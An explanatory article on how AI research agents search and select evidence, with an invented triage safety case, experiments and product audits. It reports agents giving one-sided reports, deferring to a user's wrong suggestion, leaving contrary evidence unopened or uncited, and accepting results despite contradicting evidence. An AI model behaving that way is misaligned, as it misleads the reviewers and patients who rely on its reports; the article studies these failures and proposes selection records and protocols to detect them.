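# Recording how AI research agents search and select evidence, so that reviewers can detect cherry-picking

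## Where selection happens in an AI agent's search

A research agent is an AI system that writes its own search queries, chooses what to read and produces a report with citations. People use such agents to write literature reviews, gather material for investigations and collect evidence that a product is safe. The survey *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four stages. First, the agent breaks the question into a plan of smaller goals. Second, it writes queries for each goal, taking account of what it has found so far. Third, it searches the web or a database, opens pages and filters out what looks irrelevant or repetitive. Fourth, it writes the report. The middle stages run as a loop, which *Deep Research in the Era of Agentic AI* (Jaradeh and Auer) describes as plan, act and reflect. New results change the plan, which leads to new searches.

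At each turn of the loop, the agent selects some documents and leaves out others, but readers of the finished report see only the ones it selected. The usual check, opening each citation to see whether the source supports the sentence, cannot detect a missing document. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a report can pass tests of citation support, factual accuracy and usefulness while resting on a one-sided set of sources. Cherry-picking means selecting evidence so that it favours one conclusion more than the available evidence does, whether or not anyone intended it. To detect it, a reviewer needs a selection record, which is a full account of the queries, the results and their ranking, the documents the agent opened, its exclusions with reasons, and its decision to stop.

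### An invented example: the triage safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The organisation that built the system or wants to run it usually writes the safety case. If the argument fails, that organisation faces delay, redesign or the loss of the product, so it has much more reason to look for studies that support the case than for studies that undermine it. The people who must approve the system often start from the evidence that organisation supplies.

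In this invented example, a company has built an AI tool for triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency, which nurses normally do. In its safety case, the company claims that the tool misses no more serious cases than nurses do, and a research agent gathers the evidence. The agent runs 40 queries, which return 2,400 results but only 1,500 distinct documents, because many appear more than once. The agent opens 150 documents, uses 30 in its report and excludes 120 after reading them. It never opens the other 1,350, which form the unread set.

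All 30 citations are accurate. Suppose, though, that 60 documents bear on the claim and that the agent used half of them:

| Relevant documents | Favour the claim | Count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 used in the report | 27 | 3 |
| 30 not used | 9 | 21 |
| All 60 | 36 | 24 |

The evidence cited in the report favours the tool nine to one, while the full set of evidence is split three to two. Even if every sentence in the report is true, it leaves the hospital thinking the matter is far more settled than it is.

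Xiao and colleagues measure this kind of gap as the difference between two averages. Someone first fixes a candidate pool, the set of documents against which to judge the search, and scores each document Y from −1 (against the claim) to +1 (for it). The method then compares the average over the pool's N documents, θ* = (Y₁ + … + Y_N)/N, with the average over the documents the agent read. The same arithmetic works for the documents it used. If every triage document scores either +1 or −1, the pool averages (36 − 24)/60 = +0.2 and the report's sources average (27 − 3)/30 = +0.8. Equal weights are a simplification, since one large trial can matter more than ten small ones. The method also allows weights for quality, provided someone sets them beforehand.

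### Recall and precision

Two measures from information retrieval describe how complete and how clean a search is. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search found and kept. Precision is the share of the documents kept that are relevant. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, a test of how completely agents answer list-type questions, write them as

recall = |S ∩ G| / |G| and precision = |S ∩ G| / |S|,

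where S is the set the agent submits and G is the set of correct items. In the triage example recall is 30/60, or 50%, and precision is 30/30, or 100%. Had six of the 30 documents turned out to concern hospital staffing instead, only 54 relevant documents would remain, so precision would be 24/30 (80%) and recall 24/54 (about 44%).

A reader can check the report's precision by reading the 30 documents it cites. Recall is harder to check because the report omits the other 30 relevant documents, so a reviewer has to estimate their number by sampling what the agent excluded or never opened. High recall doesn't rule out cherry-picking either. A search that finds 50 of the 60 relevant documents is still biased if the missing ten all count against the tool.

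Both figures also depend on who decides what is relevant. In *AutoSynthesis* (2026), an agent system selected studies for a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of results), and its developers compared the selection with one made by human researchers. The system included eight studies, including five of the seven the humans had chosen, for a recall of 71.4%. After examining each disagreement, the developers credited the system with six of the seven (85.7%) and judged seven of its eight studies relevant (87.5%).

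### Eight points at which evidence can tilt

Selection starts with how the question is framed. "Find evidence that the tool misses no more serious cases than nurses" invites a different search from "How do the tool's misses compare with nurses' misses?" *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial AI search systems on 168 debate questions, some of them leading, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An answer counted as one-sided unless it included statements for both sides. The research agents among these systems gave one-sided answers to between 54.7% and 94.8% of the questions, and one of them, GPT-5's research mode, argued whichever side the wording favoured. These systems date from August 2025, so the rates may well have changed.

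The queries come next, and their wording determines which literature can appear. An agent that searches for "AI triage accuracy" will find developers' evaluations sooner than hospital incident reports that use the phrase "delayed recognition". *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a literature review of specialised machine-learning models, includes a test of its database search against papers already known to be relevant. The search missed about one in seven, and the misses were concentrated among papers that avoid the field's standard terms. Early queries also influence later ones. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that once an agent follows one direction, its later searches tend to reinforce it. On BrowseComp, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers, they traced about 78% of failed searches to the early exploratory phase.

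The choice of sources can bias the evidence before the agent ranks anything. Jaradeh and Auer argue that agents over-sample open-access work because they cannot lawfully get past paywalls, and that they also pick up unreviewed blogs and press releases. If the triage company's white papers are free and the independent hospital studies are paywalled, the agent will mostly read the white papers.

Next, the agent relies on the search engine's ranking, which sorts results by how well they match the query, not by study quality. Documents far down the list get less attention. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tested an agent on 540 questions, each with one correct paper to identify. The agent later searched inside that paper 53% of the time when it first appeared among the top five results, and 21% of the time when it first appeared at ranks 51 to 200. These groups differed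 in more than rank, so the comparison does not prove that rank was the cause. However, controlled experiments, such as those in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026), show that order alone can change an agent's answer.

After a search returns results, the agent decides which ones to open, and it misses the right paper surprisingly often. In Li and Zhao's main keyword-search condition, the correct paper appeared in the results for 476 of the 540 questions. For 277 of those 476, the agent gave a wrong answer without ever opening that paper. The triage agent leaves 90% of its documents unopened. It judges these by a title and a few words of text, if at all, and it can't tell from a title like "Two years of digital triage at a rural hospital" that the tool missed heart attacks there.

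Some exclusion is unavoidable. Sampson and colleagues, whose study the guide *search strategy development* summarises, looked at 94 health reviews and found that typically only about 3% of search results were relevant. A long list of discarded documents is therefore no sign of bias in itself. The tilt comes when the agent applies its rules unevenly, for instance by dropping an unfavourable study for its small sample and keeping a favourable one of the same size. Plain error matters too:

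- For *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, a systematic review, researchers tested two Llama models on titles and abstracts. The models' recall was 67.5% and 80%, too low for the researchers to let either exclude studies on its own.
- A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, did better in *Continuous glucose monitoring for diabetes prevention in adults with prediabetes*. It flagged 339 records for exclusion, and when two of the review's authors re-screened 100 of the excluded records they found two mistakes.
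- In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a test of finding papers that inspire new research, two agents kept only 57% and 48% of the relevant papers that a search tool had placed in its top 100.

An agent's decision to stop searching can favour a conclusion even if the agent rejects no documents. Gupta and colleagues distinguish "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist", which agents confuse. One agent in *SciExplore* (2026) was looking for particular mutations in a gene called RNLS. It saw no direct match on the first page of results, concluded that no such evidence existed and stopped without trying a synonym or a genetics catalogue. Agents can also stop too soon because they have found an answer. The agent in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) tended to settle on the first explanation that looked defensible and write its report after one shallow pass. If the triage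 agent's last ten queries were still turning up unfavourable studies, stopping at 40 favoured the tool.

Last, the agent chooses what to cite. It may read an unfavourable study and then leave it out, or list it as a source without discussing it in the text. A long source list can therefore make an argument look more broadly supported than it is. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that YouChat's research mode did not cite 66% of the sources it listed, while GPT-5's cited every source it listed.

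These biases compound, though each step looks reasonable given the one before. Xiao and colleagues describe how one early supporting document can lead an agent to write similar queries, open more supporting results and stop before it reaches the counter-evidence.

### Deliberate selection, unintended bias and incompleteness

A lopsided report can result from deliberate selection, unintended bias or an incomplete search. The company might have deliberately told its agent to look only for support, or run the search five times and submitted the most flattering result. Vocabulary, paywalls and rankings can also all bias a search in the same direction, even when everyone involved acts in good faith. Other searches simply miss evidence, and the gaps need not favour any side. *TaxoBench* (2026) compares the papers agents find with those that experts cited. The best of seven agents found about 21%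 of the cited papers, and newer agents found at most 25%.

A reviewer who can see the whole pool of documents can sometimes rule out chance as the explanation for a skewed selection. If the triage agent had drawn its 30 documents at random from the 60 relevant ones, about 18 would have favoured the tool, and the probability of 27 or more doing so is roughly one in 600,000. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation, but the calculation does not show whether an instruction or a search engine caused the skew. A reader who has only the report cannot do this calculation, because the report leaves out the other 30 documents.

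### Two older practices

Medicine faced this problem long before AI agents existed. A systematic review tries to answer a specific question by gathering all the evidence that meets criteria set in advance. Cochrane, a network that produces health reviews, has a handbook that describes the aim as minimising bias through explicit methods, which reviewers document beforehand in a protocol (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024, *Chapter I*). Cochrane publishes both the protocols and the finished reviews, so readers can compare the plan with what the reviewers did. Clear reporting also lets others repeat the methods and try to verify the results (Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues, 2026, *Chapter III*). The process is slow, and a full review often takes more than two years after its protocol appears.

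Litigation is a closer match for the safety case than systematic review is, because litigants want to win, while systematic reviewers mostly want the right answer. E-discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must find and hand over relevant electronic documents. Each side searches its own files, and its opponent, who cannot see those files, must judge whether it searched properly. Even honest searchers are poor judges of their own success. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, describe a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron, in which lawyers and paralegals searched files about a train accident until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant documents. They had found 20% on average across 51 topics. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, and Grossman and Cormack warn that people often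 mistake such high precision for a sign of high recall, the share of relevant documents found. Under The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Defense of Process*, guidance from a US legal institute, a search process should be "reasonable under the circumstances", which depends partly on whether the effort was proportionate, but it need not be the best available.

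## What experiments show about one-sided searching by AI agents

To measure how far a search went wrong, an experimenter has to know what the agent could have found. In November 2026, Xiao and Yu of Amazon Web Services solved this problem by inventing the documents. A program generated 1,000 collections of 19 to 29 documents about fictional people and events, so the agents could not answer from memory and the researchers knew which answer each document supported. The documents were typically 17 or 18 words long. Ten models from five developers answered questions about them, such as who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Each agent had a fixed number of calls to two tools, a keyword search that returned up to three titles with snippets and a tool that opened one document at a time.

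Xiao and Yu ran each agent repeatedly on the same question and documents. Between runs, they changed only the order of the first results, the earlier work in the agent's history, or an answer suggested by the user.

### When the misleading document comes first

In the first test, the first page of results held one document naming the right person, one naming the wrong person and one irrelevant document. The test varied only the order of the first two. In the full collection, three documents supported the right answer and two supported the wrong one. The agent had three tool calls, enough to search once and open two documents.

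Putting the misleading document first raised the rate of wrong answers in nine of the ten models. The increases ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 to 66 for MiniMax M2.5, with Claude Opus 5 at 26 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 45.5. The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned so many empty responses that the change in order could have raised or lowered its rate. GLM-5's small increase is weak evidence that it resists misleading documents, because it declined to choose an answer in 89% of its runs, compared with 3% for Opus 5, and refusals don't count as wrong answers.

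The effect largely disappeared when the researchers put all the evidence into the prompt. Order then made no detectable difference to nine of the ten models, and the tenth, Qwen3-Next, shifted by 7.5 points. So the models can mostly handle conflicting documents in any order when given all of them in full. But a searching agent sees nine-word snippets and must use a call to open each document, so this comparison can't show which feature of searching causes the effect.

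Models also made the same kind of error in different ways. Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 misleading-first runs in which it opened a document supporting the right answer, but in 43% of the 142 runs in which it opened no such document. MiniMax opened a document supporting the right answer in 181 runs and still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them.

The order of search results also changes what agents search for next when the material is less artificial. Another group, Xiao and colleagues, ran a public agent called Open Deep Research on 36 tasks from PERSPECTRUM, a set of debate claims with evidence on both sides. They ran each task twice, ranking supporting documents first in one run and opposing documents first in the other. Both runs began with the same query, but by the fourth round the queries differed in 63.9% of the pairs and the sequence of chosen documents differed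 in 75%. On the group's scale from −1 (against) to +1 (for), the average score of the first two documents the agent chose differed by 0.58 between the two rankings. Real search engines rarely sort results this neatly by side, so the test is closer to a worst case than a typical one. The group's main contribution is an estimator that corrects for such selective reading, but it requires a log of how the agent made its choices.

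### When the agent inherits a dead end

Long investigations often pass from one session or agent to another. To imitate this, Xiao and Yu filled an agent's history with ten steps of work down a dead end, then checked whether it ever switched to a search that led towards the answer. For comparison, they gave it a history of irrelevant searches with the same length and shape.

Qwen3-Next switched in every run with no history, in 87% of runs after the irrelevant history, and in 23.5% after the dead end. Seven other models switched less often after the dead end than after the irrelevant history, by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, and MiniMax showed no effect. Attributing the work to a previous assistant instead of the agent itself made no detectable difference. A selection record therefore has to include the notes and history the agent started with, because they may have narrowed the search before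 its first query.

### When the user suggests a wrong answer

In the third test, each collection held three documents supporting each of two candidate answers. Firsthand records from the time supported the right answer, and later records supported the wrong one. In some runs, the user added that they believed the wrong answer but weren't sure, and wanted the agent to check. The agent had eight tool calls to do so.

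The table compares these runs with runs in which the user made no suggestion. "Contrary evidence" means documents that support the right answer and so contradict the suggestion. The three middle columns are in percentage points, and a negative figure means an increase.

| Model | Accuracy lost | Drop in runs that retrieved contrary evidence | Drop in runs that opened it | Wrong suggestion adopted after opening it |
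|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0% |

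The suggestion had no detectable effect on the accuracy of the last three models. Fable 5 is missing because of its empty responses.

The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to retrieve the contrary evidence. With the suggestion, 79% of Luna's queries contained the suggested name, compared with 14% without it, and the share of runs that retrieved any contrary evidence fell from 76% to about 20%. A keyword search for a name returns documents that mention it, so repeating the user's words would have much the same result even if the model had no preference for agreeing with the user.

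Qwen3-Next still retrieved contrary evidence in 66% of its runs but opened it in only 25.5%. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax usually opened it but still gave the wrong answer in many runs. MiniMax followed the false suggestion in 45% of the runs in which it opened contrary evidence. Without the suggestion, it gave the same wrong answer in 23% of such runs.

A reviewer needs a different part of the record to catch each of these failures. Luna's is visible in the queries and the results they returned, Qwen3-Next's in the list of results it left unopened, and MiniMax's only in a comparison of what it read with what it wrote. If the record listed only the documents each agent opened, Luna and Qwen3-Next would look alike and MiniMax would look thorough. For the 21 unfavourable documents that the triage agent left out of its report, the part to check depends on where the agent dropped them. The reviewer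 should examine the agent's reasons if they are among the 120 it read and excluded, but the rankings and snippets matter more if they are among the 1,350 it never opened. Other unfavourable studies may never have appeared in the results, and for those the reviewer has to start from the 40 queries.

Xiao and Yu can't say whether the agents were showing confirmation bias, trust in the user or a tendency to flatter. Correct suggestions raised accuracy, by 30.5 points in Luna's case, so deferring to the user sometimes helps. When the agents stated their own first guess instead, the effects were smaller and mostly undetectable. The larger effect of user suggestions is awkward for a safety case, because the company's claim is itself a suggestion from the user and usually appears at the top of the prompt.

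### Telling agents to look for contrary evidence

Xiao and Yu tested two instructions as remedies on six of the models, always with the wrong suggestion in place. One was to search explicitly for evidence against the agent's leading hypothesis before answering. The other was to open at least one source for each candidate answer the agent had seen. The figures are changes in percentage points from runs with the wrong suggestion and no added instruction.

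| Model | Search against the hypothesis: contrary evidence opened | Accuracy | Read both sides: contrary evidence opened | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

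The first instruction restored nearly all the accuracy that Sol had lost because of the false suggestion. GLM-5 improved by 30 points while opening hardly any more contrary evidence, so it must have made different use of what it read. MiniMax opened more contrary evidence but became less accurate, and the experiment doesn't show why. The second instruction did little for Qwen3-Next, perhaps because that instruction covers only candidates the agent has already seen.

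Xiao and Yu treat these results as exploratory, and six models are too few to show which instruction corrects which failure. But the results do show that reviewers can't reliably judge an instruction's effect by counting the contrary documents an agent opened. A reviewer who did so would conclude that the instruction had helped MiniMax and had done almost nothing for GLM-5, when the reverse was true.

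The contrary evidence in this experiment was also correct by design. A real search for counter-evidence turns up weak and false documents along with good ones, and agents can change their conclusions too easily as well as too rarely. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) exposed research agents, including Gemini Deep Research, to credible-looking but false documents. The agents sometimes adopted the false conclusions, and checks before and after the research reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The triage question also has no known correct answer, so nobody can calculate how many points of accuracy the hospital lost because of a one-sided search.

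### One-sided answers in deployed products

Auditing commercial products involves the same difficulty and relies on cruder measures. DeepTRACE, an audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, put 303 questions to public search and research products through their ordinary web pages. These were the 168 debate questions and 135 questions from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. The results describe the products as they were on 27 August 2025.

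In the table, an unsupported statement is a relevant statement that none of the listed sources supports. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the sentence.

| Product | One-sided answers | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search** | | | |
| Bing Copilot | 48.7% | 23.1% | 65.8% |
| You.com | 51.6% | 30.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 58.9% | 31.4% |
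| Perplexity | 83.4% | 31.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 90.4% | 47.0% | 39.8% |
| **Research** | | | |
| YouChat ARI | 0.0% | 62.9% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 63.1% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 63.1% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 90.2% | 62.1% |

GPT-5 Deep Research had the best-supported statements and the most accurate citations of any product, but it still answered more than half of the debate questions one-sidedly. YouChat's ARI mode always presented both sides and listed about 199 sources per answer, but those sources did not support most of its relevant statements. Every research agent except ARI gave one-sided answers to between 54.7% and 94.8% of the debate questions.

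An answer passes the one-sidedness test if it includes a single sentence for the other side, so the figures can miss badly skewed answers. They can also count an answer as one-sided when it partly meets the user's request, such as one that gives reasons for a ban when asked "why should we ban bottled water?" The figures for unsupported statements depend on an AI judge whose verdicts correlated only moderately with those of human checkers (0.62 on 100 cases). The auditors also left out the source pages they could not retrieve, about 15% of the total, which may have made some supported statements look unsupported. They did not assess whether the answers were right.

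The audit also started from finished answers and their listed sources, without the queries or the unopened results. So it can't show whether Copilot's searches missed the other side of a debate or Copilot found it and left it out. Xiao and Yu could tell the difference because they had logged every step.

### Agents that do not test their own hypotheses

Some research agents also run tests and analyse data, and their choice of tests can be as one-sided as a choice of documents. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted a 1960 experiment in which the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 obeyed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8-10-12 gets a yes and learns little. Trying 1-2-3, which breaks the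 suspected rule, also gets a yes and shows that the guess was too narrow.

Jhaveri and colleagues gave eleven language models up to 45 rounds to find rules of this kind, counting a model with its reasoning mode on and off as two. All eleven proposed more tests that fitted their current guess than tests that didn't. The ratio ranged from about 1.4:1 (Qwen3-14B without reasoning mode) to about 7:1 (Qwen3-32B with it). Models that proposed a larger share of tests that didn't fit their guess also found the rule more often. A fitting test isn't always a sign of bias, because it can refute a guess that is broader than the true rule. The hidden rules here were generally broad, which made tests that didn't fit the guess more useful.

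Two instructions borrowed from research on people helped some models. One asked the model to build a triple opposite in some respect to its last one, and the other asked it to look for two complementary rules at once. Together they raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, but these averages match the scores of the six models with reasoning mode on. The other five models' published scores average 19% with no instruction, 25% with the first and 13% with the second. As with MiniMax, advice that helped some models hurt others. The models tested include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old, and no model searched the web.

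More realistic scientific work shows a similar neglect of evidence. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains, such as identifying an unknown compound. They then analysed a sample of the agents' step-by-step records:

- In 68% of the records, the agent gathered a result and carried on without using it.
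- In 53%, it stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it.
- In 71%, it never updated a belief.
- In only 26% did contrary evidence lead it to revise one.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling, and it agreed with human experts on 95.7% of labels in a check of 25 records. But the labels describe only what the agents wrote down, and an agent may take account of a result without mentioning it. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes this problem in agents that work from a plan. They move from hypothesis to test to evidence without stating what they believe, so a reader can't trace which evidence changed a conclusion. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), researchers inspected 64 attempts at open research problems and found that agents accepted results as satisfactory at the end of a task despite contradictory evidence.

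Changing the evidence is a more direct way to test whether it affected an answer. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with 18 questions about single-cell biology data. They edited the data files so that the evidence for the answer was missing or pointed to a different answer, then ran the same agents again. Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data, and still answered 83% correctly without any data. Agents did all three of the following only 41% of the time: answer correctly, react when the evidence was missing, and follow it when it pointed to a different answer. In one run, the agent noticed that the gene it needed, PECAM1, was missing from the data and chose PECAM1 anyway as "the only option left".

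Choosing by elimination is reasonable in a multiple-choice test, so the reversed data are the fairer check. On ten questions about genes, the agents followed the reversed evidence in 58% of runs, and in 93% when Zhang and Li hid the gene names. The agents could evidently read the data, but what they already knew about the genes sometimes kept them from following the evidence.

Zhang and Li also prove that the record of a single run cannot establish whether the evidence influenced the agent's answer. Two agents can take identical steps and give identical answers on the same evidence, yet respond differently if that evidence changes. A selection record can show that the triage agent opened an unfavourable study, but to learn whether the study influenced the report, someone has to rerun the agent with the study altered or removed.

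## Fixing the question and the rules before the search

Suppose the triage company hands over a complete selection record, which shows that the agent read an unfavourable hospital audit and excluded it because it covered only 80 patients. To tell whether the agent was applying a rule about small studies or making an excuse, the reviewer still needs to know whether the rule existed before the agent read the audit. A protocol makes this possible to check, because it sets out the question, the sources, the inclusion rules and the stopping rule in writing before the search begins.

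Without a protocol, whoever runs the search can choose among many defensible rules after seeing the evidence. Someone gathering triage studies could reasonably accept or reject small samples, unreviewed reports, studies more than five years old, foreign hospitals, conference abstracts and earlier versions of the tool. Those six yes-or-no choices allow 2⁶ = 64 sets of inclusion rules, and some will favour the tool more than others. If the company tries several sets and reports only the most flattering one, it has cherry-picked, even if the rules it chose look sensible.

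*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much such choices can change a result. The paper's simulation tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards a number seen beforehand. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis rule, the results ranged from strong anchoring to the opposite effect. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as consistent evidence. This was a behavioural experiment, not a literature search, but research agents also have many settings and cost little to rerun.

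### What the protocol contains

The question should not favour either answer, since some agents argue for whichever side the wording favours. It should also define what counts as a "serious" or a "missed" case. Otherwise, the company can later choose the definition that gives the tool its best figures.

An agent's protocol needs more than the sources and inclusion rules that a human review team would list. It needs a rule for which results to open, because the agent will leave most of them unread. It also needs the exact model version and the prompts word for word, since small changes in wording can change what a model does. For experiments in which a model retrieves documents, Vaccaro asks researchers to specify the retrieval method, the document collection and any filtering or ranking. Vaccaro also recommends keeping the full inputs and outputs, because a provider can change how a model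 behaves without changing its version name.

The protocol should state the number of planned runs, because the same agent can find different documents each time. It should also include any trial searches. These are a normal way to find good search terms, but the company may also have learned from them which terms bring up unwelcome studies.

For the triage search, the protocol could fit on a page:

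| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Date and authors | 4 March 2026. The company wrote the protocol and pays for the search; the hospital agreed the text. |
| Question | How does the share of serious cases that the tool misses compare with the share that triage nurses miss? |
| Definitions | A serious case is a patient who dies, enters intensive care or has emergency surgery within 24 hours. A miss is a serious case placed in either of the two least urgent categories. The report notes where a document defines these differently. |
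| Sources | PubMed, Embase, two trial registers, the national incident database, general web search, and all the company's own evaluations, published or not. Coverage runs from January 2018 to the day of the search. |
| Inclusion rules | Any study, audit or incident report with evidence on serious cases missed by the tool or by nurses. No minimum sample size. |
| Opening results | The first three new results from each query, plus any other whose title or snippet mentions missed or delayed cases. |
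| Contrary evidence | At least 15 queries look for cases the tool missed, using terms such as "under-triage" and "delayed recognition". The hospital writes five of them. |
| Stopping rule | Stop when all the contrary-evidence queries have run and ten queries in a row have found no new eligible document. If this hasn't happened by query 40, stop and report the search as unfinished. |
| Agent | Agent version 3.2, model version of 10 February 2026, all prompts attached. |
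| Runs | One full run. The record lists any other run, including abandoned ones. Six trial queries on 2 March led to the term "under-triage". |
| Amendments | Log the date, the step in the search, the old and new wording, the reason and the documents already opened. Apply the new rule to every document. |

Excluding the 80-patient audit for its size would breach this protocol. If the last ten of the agent's 40 queries were still returning new unfavourable studies, the company would also have to describe the search as unfinished.

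### The duty to look for contrary evidence

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this, and it missed dangers that a real search might have found. An agent whose prompt opens with the company's claim starts from a similar assumption.

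Police in England and Wales have a rule to prevent this. Under the UK government's *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 (section 23(1)) Code of Practice* (2020), investigators must pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, whether they point "towards or away from the suspect". They must also record negative information that may be relevant, such as statements from people who were at the scene and saw nothing unusual. The equivalent for the triage agent is to record that it searched for recalls of the tool and found none. That result favours the company, and it is useful as evidence only if the record shows that the agent searched.

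An agent's search needs limits, as the police duty does, because nobody can run every conceivable unfavourable query. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Disclosure Manual* quotes a 2020 appeal judgment under which a line of inquiry needs "a reasonable foundation" and investigators need not make "fanciful or inherently speculative searches". For the triage tool, a reasonable foundation might be a known failure in a similar product, or a patient group, such as young children, that the developer's own studies left out. Under the manual, investigators should also document their reasons, and prosecutors should inform the court and the defence, when they decide not to request material from third parties. The company could likewise list the contrary searches it considered and rejected. The police code does not bind a company writing a safety case, so the hospital or a regulator would have to impose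 the duty.

Investigators who work from public web pages face conditions closer to a research agent's. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), sets professional standards for using online material to investigate international crimes and human rights violations. Its introduction stresses tracing content to its original source, assessing that source's credibility and verifying the content. These checks apply to material an investigator has already found, but bias can enter earlier, when the investigator designs the search. Citizen Evidence Lab's *Part One*, an article on bias in such investigations, cites the researchers McDermott, Koenig and Murray's point that an investigator who builds the search around a fixed hypothesis may overlook or dismiss content that doesn't fit it.

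A protocol should name specific queries and sources for finding counter-evidence. A general instruction to look for it is less dependable, since in Xiao and Yu's experiment such an instruction helped some models but made one less accurate. It also helps if someone with a reason to find problems writes some of the queries, so in the example the hospital writes five. But queries about failures will mostly return failures, so the protocol also includes neutral queries and applies the same inclusion rules to all the results.

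### Three ways to commit in advance

Systematic reviewers already have a standard list of what to decide beforehand. Moher, Shamseer and colleagues (2015), in *Preferred reporting items for systematic review and meta-analysis protocols (PRISMA-P) 2015 statement*, set out a checklist of 17 items. Among other things, it asks for:

- the question, including the patients, treatments, comparisons and outcomes it covers
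- the inclusion rules
- every intended source, with dates of coverage
- a draft search for at least one database, detailed enough for someone else to repeat
- the process for selecting studies
- the funder's role in developing the protocol
- a plan for documenting amendments.

Review teams can use the PRISMA-P checklist to write their plan and then file it in PROSPERO, a public register that opened in 2011. The checklist has no item for a stopping rule, and human teams rarely need one because they normally screen every record their planned search returns. An agent doesn't screen every record, so somebody has to decide in advance when it may stop.

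Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* that many e-discovery disputes arise because the two sides never agreed on what "done" means. They define completion as an agreed point at which the party handing over documents can credibly stop reviewing. Before review begins, that party's lawyers should settle what recall and precision they need, how much statistical uncertainty they will accept, and roughly what share of the collection is relevant. They should also decide how to sample the results, who will check the sample, and which findings would require more work. For a simple case, these answers fit into a one-page plan.

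Ahmadia and colleagues argue that the right recall target depends on the stakes and the cost, so they reject the common idea that a review is complete once recall reaches 75% or 80%. Courts often leave the figure open too. A 2024 order in litigation against Uber required disclosure of recall but set no percentage. The plan also covers only one set-up, so a new prompt, an updated model or a substantially different collection may mean testing again. Three of the article's five authors work for Relativity, which sells document-review software, so their optimism about AI review calls for some caution, but the case for agreeing on when a review is complete doesn't depend on that optimism.

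Negotiating the protocol gives people who doubt the expected conclusion a say in the rules while they can still change. Registering a plan on PROSPERO lets outsiders inspect it but doesn't require any of these skeptics to agree to it. For a safety case, the hospital or regulator can act as the skeptic by approving the protocol before the agent starts.

Vaccaro (2026) proposes preregistering experiments on AI agents, which means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. The proposal takes into account that agents can repeat their work quickly and at little cost, which older approaches had less need to consider. Horton and colleagues had argued that preregistration offers little when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes selective reporting worse, because researchers can try many versions and report only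 the one that worked. In the proposed template, researchers state how many prompts and models they tried during development and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. They must also name every model they plan to test and report the results for all of them, because results from all three planned models are better evidence than the best three results from six.

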